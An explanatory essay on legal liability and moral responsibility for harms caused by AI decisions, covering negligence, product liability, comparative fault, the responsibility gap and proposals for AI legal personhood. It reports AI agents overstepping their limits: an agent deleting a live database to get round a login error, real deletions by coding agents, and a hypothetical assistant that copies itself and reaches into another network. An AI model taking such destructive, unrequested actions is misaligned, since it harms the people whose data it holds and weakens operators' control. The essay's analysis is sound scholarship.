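# Liability for harms caused by AI decisions, and how courts and juries judge machine and human errors

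## How a court decides who pays for a harm

Liability for AI decisions is the part of private law that determines who must pay when an AI system's output injures someone or costs them money. It has few rules of its own. A model is not a legal person (an entity that can hold rights and duties and be a party in court), so courts look for a human or a company to hold liable. They apply rules that earlier judges developed for car crashes, faulty machines and careless employees. Separate research, much of it by psychologists, concerns whether the people who apply these rules treat a machine's mistake as they would the same mistake by a person.

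In a hypothetical case, a software company keeps appointment and billing records for veterinary clinics. It runs an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to answer questions, open files, run commands and log in to other services. One of the company's engineers tells the agent to delete some old test files. The agent meets a login error and, to get round it, deletes a live database holding one clinic's records, which nobody had asked it to do. The clinic loses $100,000 through the expense of rebuilding the records and the bookings it misses in the meantime. It had never downloaded the monthly copy that the company advised its customers to keep.

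Real events have come close to this. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent wiped the database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and the rental businesses temporarily lost their bookings and customer records. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that the agent had not asked for confirmation. Two days after the deletion, he announced that the data had been recovered. Nine months earlier, an agent from Replit, a coding platform, wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze on system changes (Fortune, 2025).

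### The parties and the decision

The clinic's case involves four parties: the developer, which built the model; the deployer, the software company that put the agent to work; the user, the engineer who typed the instruction; and the victim, the clinic. Actual supply chains are often longer. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. One firm can also hold more than one role. PocketOS was answerable to its customers because it ran the agent that did the damage, but it was also a victim.

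The deletion counts as an AI decision because no person chose it and no programmer wrote it in advance. That test comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice, which published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. The taskforce defines AI as technology that is autonomous. *AI liability*, a summary of the statement by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists the difficulties that follow from autonomy: an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning, and limited control by the user. If the engineer had written a script to erase every file older than a year, and the clinic's records had been older than that, the deletion would have been the engineer's decision.

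Autonomy does not always affect the legal result. The taskforce observed in its earlier draft that autonomy will have no causal relevance in many cases of harm from AI, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. If the company kept only one copy of the clinic's records, on one disk, a power surge could also have destroyed them, and the complaint about the missing backup would be the same.

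### Negligence

Most claims between strangers rest on negligence, the most common tort (a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation). A person is negligent if they cause harm by failing to take the reasonable care they owed the injured party. The elements of negligence in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) are close to those that English courts use, and the plaintiff (the party that sues) must prove all of them.

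The first is a duty of care. A company that takes in other people's records for a fee would struggle to deny that it owed some care in handling them. The developer has a less direct relationship with those people. A&O Shearman reports the taskforce's view that the maker of a narrowly targeted application may owe a duty to people likely to be hurt by the application's hidden errors, while the maker of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one for uses it could not foresee.

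The court next considers breach, which means falling below the standard of care. That standard is what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's position or, for a doctor or a lawyer, what a competent member of the profession would have done. The court examines the choices people made about the agent. Someone gave it permission to delete live data, someone decided it could do so without a human confirming the command, and perhaps nobody arranged for a backup it couldn't reach.

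The breach must then have caused the loss in fact. The usual test is whether the loss would have happened "but for" the breach. A claim that looks strong can fail this test. Suppose the company was at fault for not including a confirmation step, but the evidence shows that the engineer approved every such request without reading it. The clinic would lose because the step would not have prevented the loss.

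The harm must also have been reasonably foreseeable. American lawyers treat this as part of "proximate cause", the requirement that the link between breach and injury be direct enough to justify liability. The taskforce does not think defendants can easily escape liability because software is unpredictable. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes its view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A company therefore need not have foreseen this deletion on this evening, only that an agent might do this kind of thing. Since the reports about Replit and PocketOS, it could hardly argue that nobody expects an agent to delete a live database.

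Finally, the claimant must have suffered a kind of damage that the law recognises, and this is the weak point in the clinic's case. Courts readily compensate for injury and property damage, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss, such as missing revenue. For such claims, English law requires a special relationship in which one party assumed responsibility to the other. The clinic can probably show such a relationship with the company that held its records, but probably not with a developer it has never dealt with.

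### Other routes to compensation

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm even if it took every sensible precaution. One reason courts give for applying this rule to businesses is that a business can usually absorb a loss, or insure against it, more easily than the person who suffered it.

Product liability is the best-known form. The plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. Whether an AI agent is a "product" is disputed. Many American courts have historically limited the category to tangible things, and some have recently extended it to certain software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026). English law is narrower. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only inside a physical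 product, and in practice only consumers can use it to claim for damaged property. If software deleted a veterinary clinic's database, the clinic's claim under the Act would fail.

Vicarious liability makes one person, usually an employer, pay for a tort committed by another, usually an employee. If the engineer carelessly gave the agent the wrong password in the course of their work, the company is liable for that carelessness even if its managers did nothing wrong. As the taskforce reads English law, the doctrine requires a human wrongdoer, because the agent is not a person who can commit a tort.

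The clinic's lawyer would probably look first to contract law. The parties to a contract decide what each will be liable for, and a party that breaks an unqualified promise is in breach even if it was careful. In HSF Kramer's example, a supplier that warrants a certain level of accuracy is liable when the system falls short of it. The taskforce expects contract to be the main way of dividing liability within AI supply chains. But contract has limits for a victim. The company's standard terms may cap what it owes at, say, a year's fees, and the clinic has no contract with the developer.

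Plaintiffs can plead several of these grounds at once and choose whom to sue. In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, a New York case about sexualised images that a chatbot made from photographs of the plaintiff, the complaint combines strict liability for defective design, manufacture and warnings with negligence, public nuisance and other claims. It names only the company that created the tool as a defendant, not the users who typed the prompts, according to National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

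### How much the victim gets

Compensatory damages are meant to put the victim back where it was before the harm. For the clinic, that is the $100,000. A person with a bodily injury could also recover for pain and suffering, which is harder to value in money. Punitive damages are added to punish the defendant. American courts reserve them for egregious behaviour, and constitutional or statutory limits may restrict the amount. Carelessness on a single evening would not normally justify them. The clinic would have a much better argument for them if the company's managers left the agent running after learning that it had wiped two other customers' databases.

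The clinic's failure to keep a copy also counts. Under comparative fault, the jury divides responsibility in percentages and the victim's compensation shrinks by its own share. Say the jurors put 20% on the clinic, 50% on the company (including what it owes for its engineer) and 30% on the developer. The clinic recovers

$100,000 × (1 − 0.20) = $80,000.

If each defendant pays only its own share, the company owes $50,000 and the developer owes $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the clinic could collect the whole $80,000 from either of them.

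American states apply different versions of this rule, and the differences can decide a case. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who study how people divide fault for harms from generative AI, describe the main ones. Under contributory negligence, an old doctrine that Maryland still follows, a victim with any share of the fault gets nothing, so the clinic, at 20% fault, would lose its entire claim. Another version bars recovery once the victim's share reaches half, so the clinic would collect $51,000 if the jury found it 49% at fault and nothing at 50%. In English law, by contrast, contributory negligence is a partial defence that reduces the award. The taskforce expects this defence to come up mainly in commercial disputes, for example when a user ignores the warnings supplied with a system or fails to step in when errors first appear.

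### Who decides, and how rarely

In an American civil trial, the judge rules on the law, including what evidence the jury may hear, and explains to the jurors what they have to decide. The jurors find the facts and decide whether the defendant is responsible and, if so, how much it must pay. To find for the plaintiff, they need only think its case is more likely true than not, according to the federal judiciary's guide *Civil Cases*. If both sides give up their right to a jury, the judge does both jobs. A judge can also end a case before trial if the plaintiff has too little evidence for a jury to consider.

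Civil juries are rare outside the United States, which Lerner and Thomas describe in *The Seventh Amendment* as almost the only country that still requires civil jury trials. Continental European legal systems have no tradition of civil juries. In England, the Senior Courts Act 1981 keeps a qualified right to a jury for claims such as fraud, malicious prosecution and false imprisonment. A judge alone hears every other High Court claim of this type unless the court orders otherwise. If the clinic's case were brought in London, one judge would decide it and, unlike an American jury, give reasons for the result.

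Very few civil disputes reach trial in the United States or in England and Wales. U.S. federal courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to 30 September 2025. U.S. Courts' *Table C-4* shows that 1,681 of these reached trial, 1,182 of them before a jury, or about three jury trials per thousand cases. The share reaching trial has fallen to 0.4% from 4.3% in 1990, the earlier figure coming from U.S. Courts' *Table 4.10*. These figures leave out state courts, where much tort litigation takes place, but Lerner and Thomas also put the share of filed civil cases that juries decide below 1%. In England and Wales, claimants brought 512,000 county court claims between April and June 2025, and about 12,000 claims went to trial in the same months, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2025). Most of the claims brought were for sums of money, so these figures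 are a poor guide to injury claims in particular.

Judges dismiss some cases before trial and plaintiffs drop others, but most civil cases end in a settlement. The American Bar Association's *Steps in a Trial* notes that a settlement does not usually state that anyone was right or wrong. If the software company paid the clinic $60,000 to settle, an outsider could not tell whether the company feared a finding of negligence, disliked the publicity or wanted to save on legal fees.

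Even fewer cases about AI have been decided. The Congressional Research Service found in August 2026 that American lawsuits over health-related AI were generally at an early stage, with no findings on the merits. Whittaker writes that few AI liability cases have reached the English courts. Researchers who study how people judge such cases therefore mostly invent them. They write a short case, called a vignette, vary one detail between groups of mock jurors, and ask each group to decide it. One of the four cases Nguyen and colleagues used is a data loss much like the clinic's, with a victim who had ignored advice to make backups.

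The clinic's lawyer has to work out who can be held responsible for the deletion, which could be the agent itself, the company that ran it, the developer or, in the worst case, nobody. The lawyer also has to guess how a judge or jury will react to software having done it, and whether the verdict would be the same if the engineer had wiped the database by hand, with the same permissions and the same $100,000 loss. Legal doctrine and philosophy help mainly with the first problem, while the second requires evidence about how people judge.

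## Whether a model can deserve blame

The owner of the veterinary clinic might say that the AI agent was responsible for the loss of the records. That is true if "responsible" means that the agent caused the loss. Whether the agent deserves blame and whether anyone owes the clinic $100,000 are separate questions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished these meanings of "responsible" in the 1960s. Much of the disagreement about AI and blame comes from writers using the word in different senses.

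### What "responsible" can mean

Hart used a story about a sea captain to distinguish four senses of responsibility, which Karin Boxer discusses in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain got drunk every night of his last voyage and lost his ship. He was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew because that duty came with the job (role-responsibility). He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his conduct caused it (causal responsibility). He attributed the loss to exceptional winter storms, which can also be responsible in this sense. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane enough to understand and control them (capacity-responsibility). The courts found him criminally responsible for his negligent conduct and, in separate civil proceedings, responsible for the loss of life and property (liability-responsibility).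 Hart also described a moral form of liability-responsibility, which is close to what most people mean by deserving blame.

In the clinic's case, the agent is causally responsible for the deletion. The software company's role was to look after the records, and its engineer is an adult of sound mind. A court could hold the company liable for the loss without deciding whether anyone there deserves moral blame.

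Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thought that Hart had neglected a more basic sense of responsibility, which is the ability to explain oneself as a rational being by offering a justification or an excuse, even a bad one. A man who is shoved into a passer-by has no such explanation for the collision, and Gardner likens him to a fridge. Babies lack the ability altogether. A language model is harder to classify because it readily writes an excuse on request, but the text alone does not show that the model had the reasons stated in it.

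### The responsibility gap

The worry that nobody at all may be responsible goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap*, published in 2004. The argument runs as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The people who make and operate a learning machine cannot predict or control some of the particular things it does.
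3. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible either.
4. For those things, therefore, nobody is responsible.

Matthias took his first premise, that blame requires control, from ordinary practice. A manufacturer's manual tells the operator what a machine will do, and the operator then takes over control of it. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, people hold the manufacturer responsible. Sometimes neither the operator nor the manufacturer has control. His example is a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss.

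For the second premise, Matthias gave the vehicle software that learns. It stores pictures of the terrain it has crossed, with estimates of how hard each crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. The vehicle falls into a hole again, but this time the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and correctly coded, and that the vehicle gathered the misleading data itself after landing. Matthias also described an office lift that learns traffic patterns by trial and error, and so has to make some errors. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum and still be unable to predict this wait.

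Matthias did not really argue for the third premise. In a footnote, he set aside whether machines are truly intelligent because the gap concerned the human side of the relationship.

A similar problem can arise even if the clinic's agent learned nothing on the job. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates the gap for current AI agents and emphasizes the number of contributors more. The deployer writes standing instructions, the user adds a request, the model generates further text, and tools or other agents supply results. No person involved fully controls the output.

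### A test case from war

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, supplied the missing defence of the third premise, with a much harsher example than a late lift. An aircraft run by an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. The system attacks for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a targeting error. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

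Sparrow considered three candidates for blame. The programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but they may have warned the military that the system could attack the wrong targets. A system that learns from experience can also make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

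The commanding officer looks like a better candidate for blame. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place, and remains responsible when they do. Sparrow accepted this comparison for existing weapons but rejected it for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders would no longer determine what it did.

The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argued that people can hold a machine responsible only if they can punish it, and that they can punish it only if it can suffer in a way others would find morally compelling. He doubted that machines ever would. He concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because in a just war someone must be able to answer for the deaths.

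Sparrow's argument depends on a machine being autonomous enough to relieve the officer of responsibility but not enough of an agent to bear that responsibility itself. He compared such a machine to a child soldier, who makes real decisions but does not fully understand their moral significance. The comparison arguably weakens his argument, because most people would not consider an officer less guilty for arming a ten-year-old instead of an adult.

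### Where the argument can fail

The premise about control is open to challenge because it focuses on the last event in the chain and leaves out the earlier decision to use the machine. Matthias conceded in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling that type of lift without proper warnings. He treated this as a separate point, but it would often be the main issue in a lawsuit. Although nobody at the software company chose to delete the clinic's records, someone did choose to let the agent delete live data without asking.

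Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, proposed a more formal version of this reply to Sparrow. A person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, which they called "blank check" responsibility. This would guarantee that someone answers for the deaths, but it is less clear that agreeing in advance makes a person deserve blame for an act they could not have prevented.

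Matthias also asked for more exact foresight than blame often requires. He dismissed the reply that a manufacturer may know its lifts' behaviour statistically, for instance that 97% of them run within 1% of their best performance, because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But a drunk driver is to blame for taking a risk even though he doesn't know which pedestrian he will hit. Suppose the software company knows that its agent will wipe about one live database a year among 10,000 clinics. It can't tell which clinic will be affected, but it knows enough to consider a confirmation step, a separate backup and a warning. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce similarly asked whether that kind of act was foreseeable.

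These replies do not cover situations where a company takes every sensible precaution against a small risk that was worth running, and the harm happens anyway. In that case, perhaps nobody deserves blame. But the same was true of the technician in the Martian sandstorm, whose vehicle was not a learning machine. Learning machines may make blameless accidents more common, or harder to distinguish from careless ones, without creating a new kind of accident.

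It can be hard to find a single guilty individual in a company, because a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members believes. McDonald (2023) illustrates this in *AI Systems and Liability* with a hiring committee. Three panellists vote on whether a candidate meets three criteria, and each thinks the candidate fails a different one. Each criterion passes by two votes to one, so the committee finds that the candidate meets all three, which no panellist believes. A software company could approve an unsafe agent in much the same way, with one team checking its permissions, another the backups and a third the instructions. The decision could be bad even if no employee's part in it was. The philosopher Christian List has suggested that some AI systems resemble group agents and could bear a form of moral and legal responsibility.

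Others dispute the third premise directly. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues that AI systems can deserve blame, and notes that writers on the gap mean different things by it. Sparrow asked whether a machine can deserve punishment, while others ask whether anyone must explain and justify what it did. A machine might be blameworthy in some sense without being able to suffer.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) disagrees and calls the gap a "mirage". It argues that current AI systems have no standing as moral agents, so they cannot take a share of responsibility away from people. It holds designers responsible for the system's architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use it, and operators for checking its output. This is a good reason not to let a company blame its software, but it does not prove that some human is always to blame. Even if the machine has no moral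 standing, an accident can still be nobody's fault.

### The wish to punish

Even if the compensation problem can be solved, victims may want more than money. Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves to be punished. When robots cause the harm, he argued, they will find nobody suitable, and this will happen more as robots do more of the world's work. The robots will lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored its risk. Large teams build these systems, so any remaining blame spreads thinly over many people.

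Danaher based his claim about what people want on psychological experiments, especially work by Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people match punishment to the wrongdoing and the wrongdoer's blameworthiness, even when they say they favour deterrence. Several of the experiments reviewed in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) found that some people also blame the machine. Danaher did not think that blaming machines solved the problem. A manufacturer could exploit this tendency by making its robots seem more human, so that they drew blame the company deserved.

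Another proposal would hold senior managers responsible for their robots' actions, as military commanders are for their troops'. As a warning, Danaher cited the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for his soldiers' war crimes in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of what they had done. A rule strict enough to always hold someone responsible will sometimes punish the wrong person, but a less strict rule might again leave no one to punish.

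In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that there is any responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* sums up his reasoning as a dilemma. If responsibility for the harm can be traced to a human, there is no gap. If it cannot, and the machine is not a fitting subject of blame, then it was a mistake to demand a culprit. Tigard also thinks that people hold others to account for reasons other than whether they deserve blame. According to a passage quoted in *Find the Gap*, the aim is often to help others learn from their mistakes and to discourage them from repeating the harm. A company can do a good deal of this after a deletion by explaining what happened and changing the agent's permissions.

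Danaher and Tigard disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Danaher accepted that if nobody deserves punishment, no deserving person has escaped it. The gap he described is between the public's wish to punish someone and what anyone deserves, and Tigard's dilemma does not remove that wish. Danaher feared people would pick scapegoats or lose trust in the courts. He also thought the gap might help people who want criminal justice to rely less on retribution.

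### Criminal intent, retraining and deletion

Criminal courts have to consider whether a defendant deserves blame, because a conviction condemns a person as well as punishing them. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, observed that in advanced legal systems liability to punishment, at least for serious crimes, depends on certain mental conditions. A person who was unconscious, or mistaken about the physical consequences of a movement, has an excuse. A nurse who kills a patient by injecting poison from a bottle that someone else labelled as saline has not committed murder. Lawyers call the required state of mind *mens rea*, or a guilty mind.

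Danaher wrote that punishment usually requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. The engineer would not meet that threshold by giving the agent the wrong password through ordinary carelessness. Managers who kept the agent running after it had wiped two other customers' databases would come much closer to meeting it, if some offence covered the damage.

The agent deleted the database to get round a login error, which can look intentional, but a system can work towards a result without understanding that the result wrongs anyone. Before modern language models, Danaher doubted that AI systems needed anything like human beliefs or intentions to perform well, or that they would be sensitive to moral reasons. Better performance since then does not by itself show that they are sensitive to moral reasons.

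In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) examined how criminal law could respond when an AI system causes harm and no human criminal can be identified. Their examples of AI conduct that would be criminal if a person did it include buying illegal drugs and running over pedestrians. They took seriously the option of convicting the AI itself where it acts autonomously and its conduct cannot be reduced to a person's crime, but they preferred modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

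The obvious punishments for a convicted model are retraining and deletion. Under Sparrow's test, people who punish a party that turns out to be innocent should feel that they have seriously wronged it and owe it something. Suppose the developer deletes the model and then learns from the logs that an engineer typed the command that caused the harm. The developer has wasted a great deal of money but has not wronged the model, unless the model could suffer.

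Retraining a model is more like recalling a car with bad brakes than punishing a person. It may prevent another deletion, which is a good reason to do it, and the developer pays for it. Deleting the model has a further problem, because removing the copy that ran on the software company's server would leave identical copies running for other customers.

A court that wanted the agent changed would have to direct its order to someone. Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, note that courts are used to ordering people and companies to do or stop doing things, under threat of penalties for contempt. Ordering a robot not to do something will often be difficult, and ordering it to act may be harder. The threat of contempt works on the developer because its directors can read the order and the company can lose money if it disobeys.

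### Payment without blame

Civil courts can mostly avoid asking whether a model can deserve blame, because compensation does not require a guilty mind. An engineer whose carelessness falls well short of a crime may still have committed a tort, in which case the company must pay.

Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, and thought that the gap threatened the foundations of liability. He was partly right about negligence. Danaher, following the law professor Ryan Calo, accepted that a victim could go without compensation if a robot's behaviour was not reasonably foreseeable. But he thought that legislators and courts could fill a gap in compensation much more easily than one in retribution. He suggested combining strict and vicarious liability, though the existing rules would not cover every claim.

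McDonald objects that strict liability can be unfair to developers, who would pay for acts they could not have foreseen, and that it might slow development and make users less careful. Those are serious objections to a badly drawn rule. They have less force against the basic idea, because an order to pay need not imply that the payer did anything wrong. The statistic that Matthias found useless for assigning blame is also just what an insurer needs. With one $100,000 loss a year among 10,000 clinics, the expected cost is

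$100,000 ÷ 10,000 = $10 per clinic per year.

The company can add that amount to its price, or pay an insurer somewhat more to take on the risk. If the company is bankrupt and uninsured, a public compensation fund of the kind Danaher mentions could pay the clinic instead.

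## Whether a model can be sued

*Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) reports that no court has yet treated an AI as a legal person, so it would be pointless for the veterinary clinic to sue the AI agent that deleted its records. A legislature could in principle change this with a short statute, since companies already pay damages without having a mind that could be guilty. It would be much harder to make sure that a victim who won such a case got any money.

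### What a defendant needs

Legal personhood is a set of separate capacities, such as owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued. The legal theorist Visa Kurki, whom Kalantry quotes, compares it to ownership, which also consists of several rights that the law can separate. A company has many of these capacities but cannot marry or vote. A young child can own a house but usually cannot make a binding contract to sell it.

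American law has often changed which parts of legal personhood it grants, and to whom. The former federal judge Forrest (2024), in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, points out that it has denied rights to some humans while granting them to companies, and has never had a single definition of a person. A legislature could therefore let people sue a model without giving the model a vote or any protection against deletion. Courts are less likely to do this on their own. Banteka (2021), in *Artificially Intelligent Persons*, examined American courts' reasons for granting personhood to artificial entities since 1809. The reasons varied more than many scholars had assumed, but Banteka concluded that they do not support personhood for AI.

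A useful defendant needs a fixed identity, so that the court knows who did the harm and who owes the money. It needs assets, or the claimant cannot collect on the judgment. Someone must accept court papers, instruct lawyers and agree to settlements on its behalf. It should also respond to sanctions, because the threat of paying damages is supposed to make defendants more careful.

### A model on a thousand servers

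Suppose the developer's model runs on a thousand servers, and one copy deletes the clinic's database on a Monday. On Friday, the developer replaces all thousand copies with an updated version. The clinic's lawyer now has to name a defendant.

The lawyer could name the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. But 999 other copies with the same weights caused no harm, and the developer retired those weights on Friday. The copy that ran the command seems a better candidate, but it may have existed for only a few minutes. Another candidate is the whole working session, including the engineer's request, the company's standing instructions and the agent's permissions. The session best explains the deletion, since a copy with narrower permissions could not have carried it out, but people supplied most of its parts. The lawyer could also name the product, whose name would stay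 the same after the update, but the claim would then be against the brand's owner.

Suing a model is harder when several agents are involved. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model and a group of small open-source agents. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the connection.

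Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects each action to a human or company, from "thick" identity, which sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals. They consider thick identity necessary if the law is to deter agents directly. In their example of identical twins, if Anna always takes the punishment for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If the twins share one goal and do not mind which of them achieves it, punishing only one has little effect. Copies of a model could resemble either pair of twins, depending on their instructions.

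The clinic needs only thin identity. It should be able to tell from the login records which company ran the agent, and that company, unlike the agent, has a name, an address and a bank account. The hosting firm owns the server, and the software company collects the clinic's fees. The developer owns the weights, so a court that gave them to the clinic would be taking the developer's property.

Nobody has authority to represent the model in court either. It could draft its own defence, but it could not bind anyone to a settlement. If the developer's lawyers spoke for it, they would have a conflict of interest, because the developer might benefit if the model took all the blame.

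There is better, though limited, evidence that models respond to sanctions. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents already work around costs and obstacles, and they built an interactive simulation in which language models change their choices as the legal penalties change. This suggests that a model takes account of a penalty it has learned about. It does not show that a model would respond to the prospect of a damages award two years after the deletion, when it would have no money to lose and the developer would have replaced it long before.

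### Why companies and ships work

A company can be sued even though it is not a physical thing and may replace every employee. Registration gives it a name that outlasts its staff. It holds money separately from its owners, and its directors can hire lawyers and sign settlements. After a large judgment, owners lose part of their investment and managers may lose their jobs, so people inside the company have reasons to prevent another. Copying and updating a model therefore need not make a lawsuit impossible. Legislators could create a registered entity with its own money and make it liable for whatever model it was running. People could still sue that entity after the model was updated, just as they can sue a company after its staff change.

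Ships are a more unusual precedent, because admiralty law, which governs claims arising at sea, lets a claimant bring an action *in rem*, meaning against the ship itself. A court officer arrests the ship in port. The owner usually posts security to free it, and if nobody does, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimant from the proceeds. In *The China* (1868), the U.S. Supreme Court held a ship liable for a collision caused by a pilot whom state law had required it to take on board. English courts now regard the shipowner as the real defendant in *in rem* actions.

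The arrangement works because a ship is valuable and hard to hide, and its owner wants it back. The ship may be within the court's reach even when the owner is on another continent. None of this requires the ship to have intentions. A model's weights can be worth far more than a ship, but the developer keeps other copies, so seizing one server would put little pressure on the developer. A self-driving truck is more like a ship, because a court could hold it until its owner posted security, although the truck might be worth much less than an injured person's claim.

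### The case for an electronic person

Lawrence Solum made an early case for taking the idea seriously in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). He asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit. One objection was that an AI could not compensate the beneficiaries if it broke its duties. Solum replied that it could be insured, as human trustees often are.

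In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good the damage they cause. The other options it listed included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in an October 2020 resolution on AI liability, the Parliament stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

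Recent proposals mostly avoid the question of what an AI is. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and three co-authors, treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that societies assign to solve particular problems. A society could therefore make an AI agent a target for sanctions without first deciding whether it is conscious. Forrest makes a more moral argument, that an AI should get the benefit of the doubt if people cannot tell whether it is sentient. That may be a reason to protect an AI, but it is not much of a reason to sue one. The law protects dogs from cruelty, for example, but a person bitten by a dog still sues the owner.

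Salib and Goldstein proposed in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems should be able to hold property, make contracts and bring tort claims, so that they would have something to lose from conflict with humans. With Arbel, they now propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which could hold property and be sued. AIs would run it and identifiable humans would own it. An AI would need a secure digital certificate, traceable to the owners, to act on the company's behalf. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI managers to guard the company's money and computing power by sharing control only with agents that have the same goals, and they expect companies that do this badly to go broke.

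They justify going beyond human liability mainly by comparing an AI agent to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. If the law could hold only Wal-Mart liable, it would miss the person best able to prevent the killings, because the employee knows what he is planning and the company often does not. The comparison is fair when an agent's owners took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the harm. It has less force in the clinic's case, since the software company could have prevented the deletion by changing one permission. The certificate also suits contracts better than accidents, because a bank can refuse a transfer that lacks one, but an agent can delete a database without showing one to anybody. And if the law relies on the market to drive out careless A-corps, some victims will bear losses in the meantime.

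Delaware, where many American companies are registered, has come closest to making it possible to sue a model. A June 2026 draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create an "artificial intelligence company" with one owner and an AI agent as its manager. The company could sue and be sued in its own name. It would need a registered agent with a staffed office to receive court papers, a human contact for its owner, and a minimum amount of cash that the Secretary of State would set. If the AI agent stopped working, the owner would have 30 days to appoint another, and the company would remain the same defendant. The draft also includes a presumption that the AI agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts, so a plaintiff would not have to prove what went on inside it.

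John Nay, chief executive of the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, are promoting the plan. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), they say the new form would give victims a defined entity to seek damages from, and warn that AI-run businesses will otherwise move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. The companies would operate only in a supervised 30-month trial, and officials could suspend them. Cyndie Romer, a state representative, told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider the proposal until 2027.

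### Who pays the other $9 million

The best-known case against AI personhood is *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. They accepted that the law could create a purely synthetic person but argued that it should not, because people could use such a person to escape liability for what they did with it, and its victims might be unable to hold it to account.

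Suppose an AI entity with $1 million causes ten businesses to lose $1 million each. If only the entity is liable and the businesses split its money equally, each gets $100,000. Insurance would cover more of the loss, but only up to the policy's limit. If the entity's maker is also liable for the whole loss and can afford to pay it, every business is paid in full.

| Who is liable | Victims receive | Victims lose |
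|---|---|---|
| The AI entity alone | $1 million | $9 million |
| The AI entity, with $4 million of insurance | $5 million | $5 million |
| The AI entity and its maker | $10 million | nothing |

The liability shield also affects how careful the maker is. Say that a safeguard costing $200,000 a year would cut the annual chance of this accident from 5% to 1%. It would reduce the expected harm by

0.04 × $10,000,000 = $400,000 a year,

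so it is well worth buying. But a maker that can lose only the $1 million it put into the entity would save

0.04 × $1,000,000 = $40,000 a year,

and has a financial reason to do without it.

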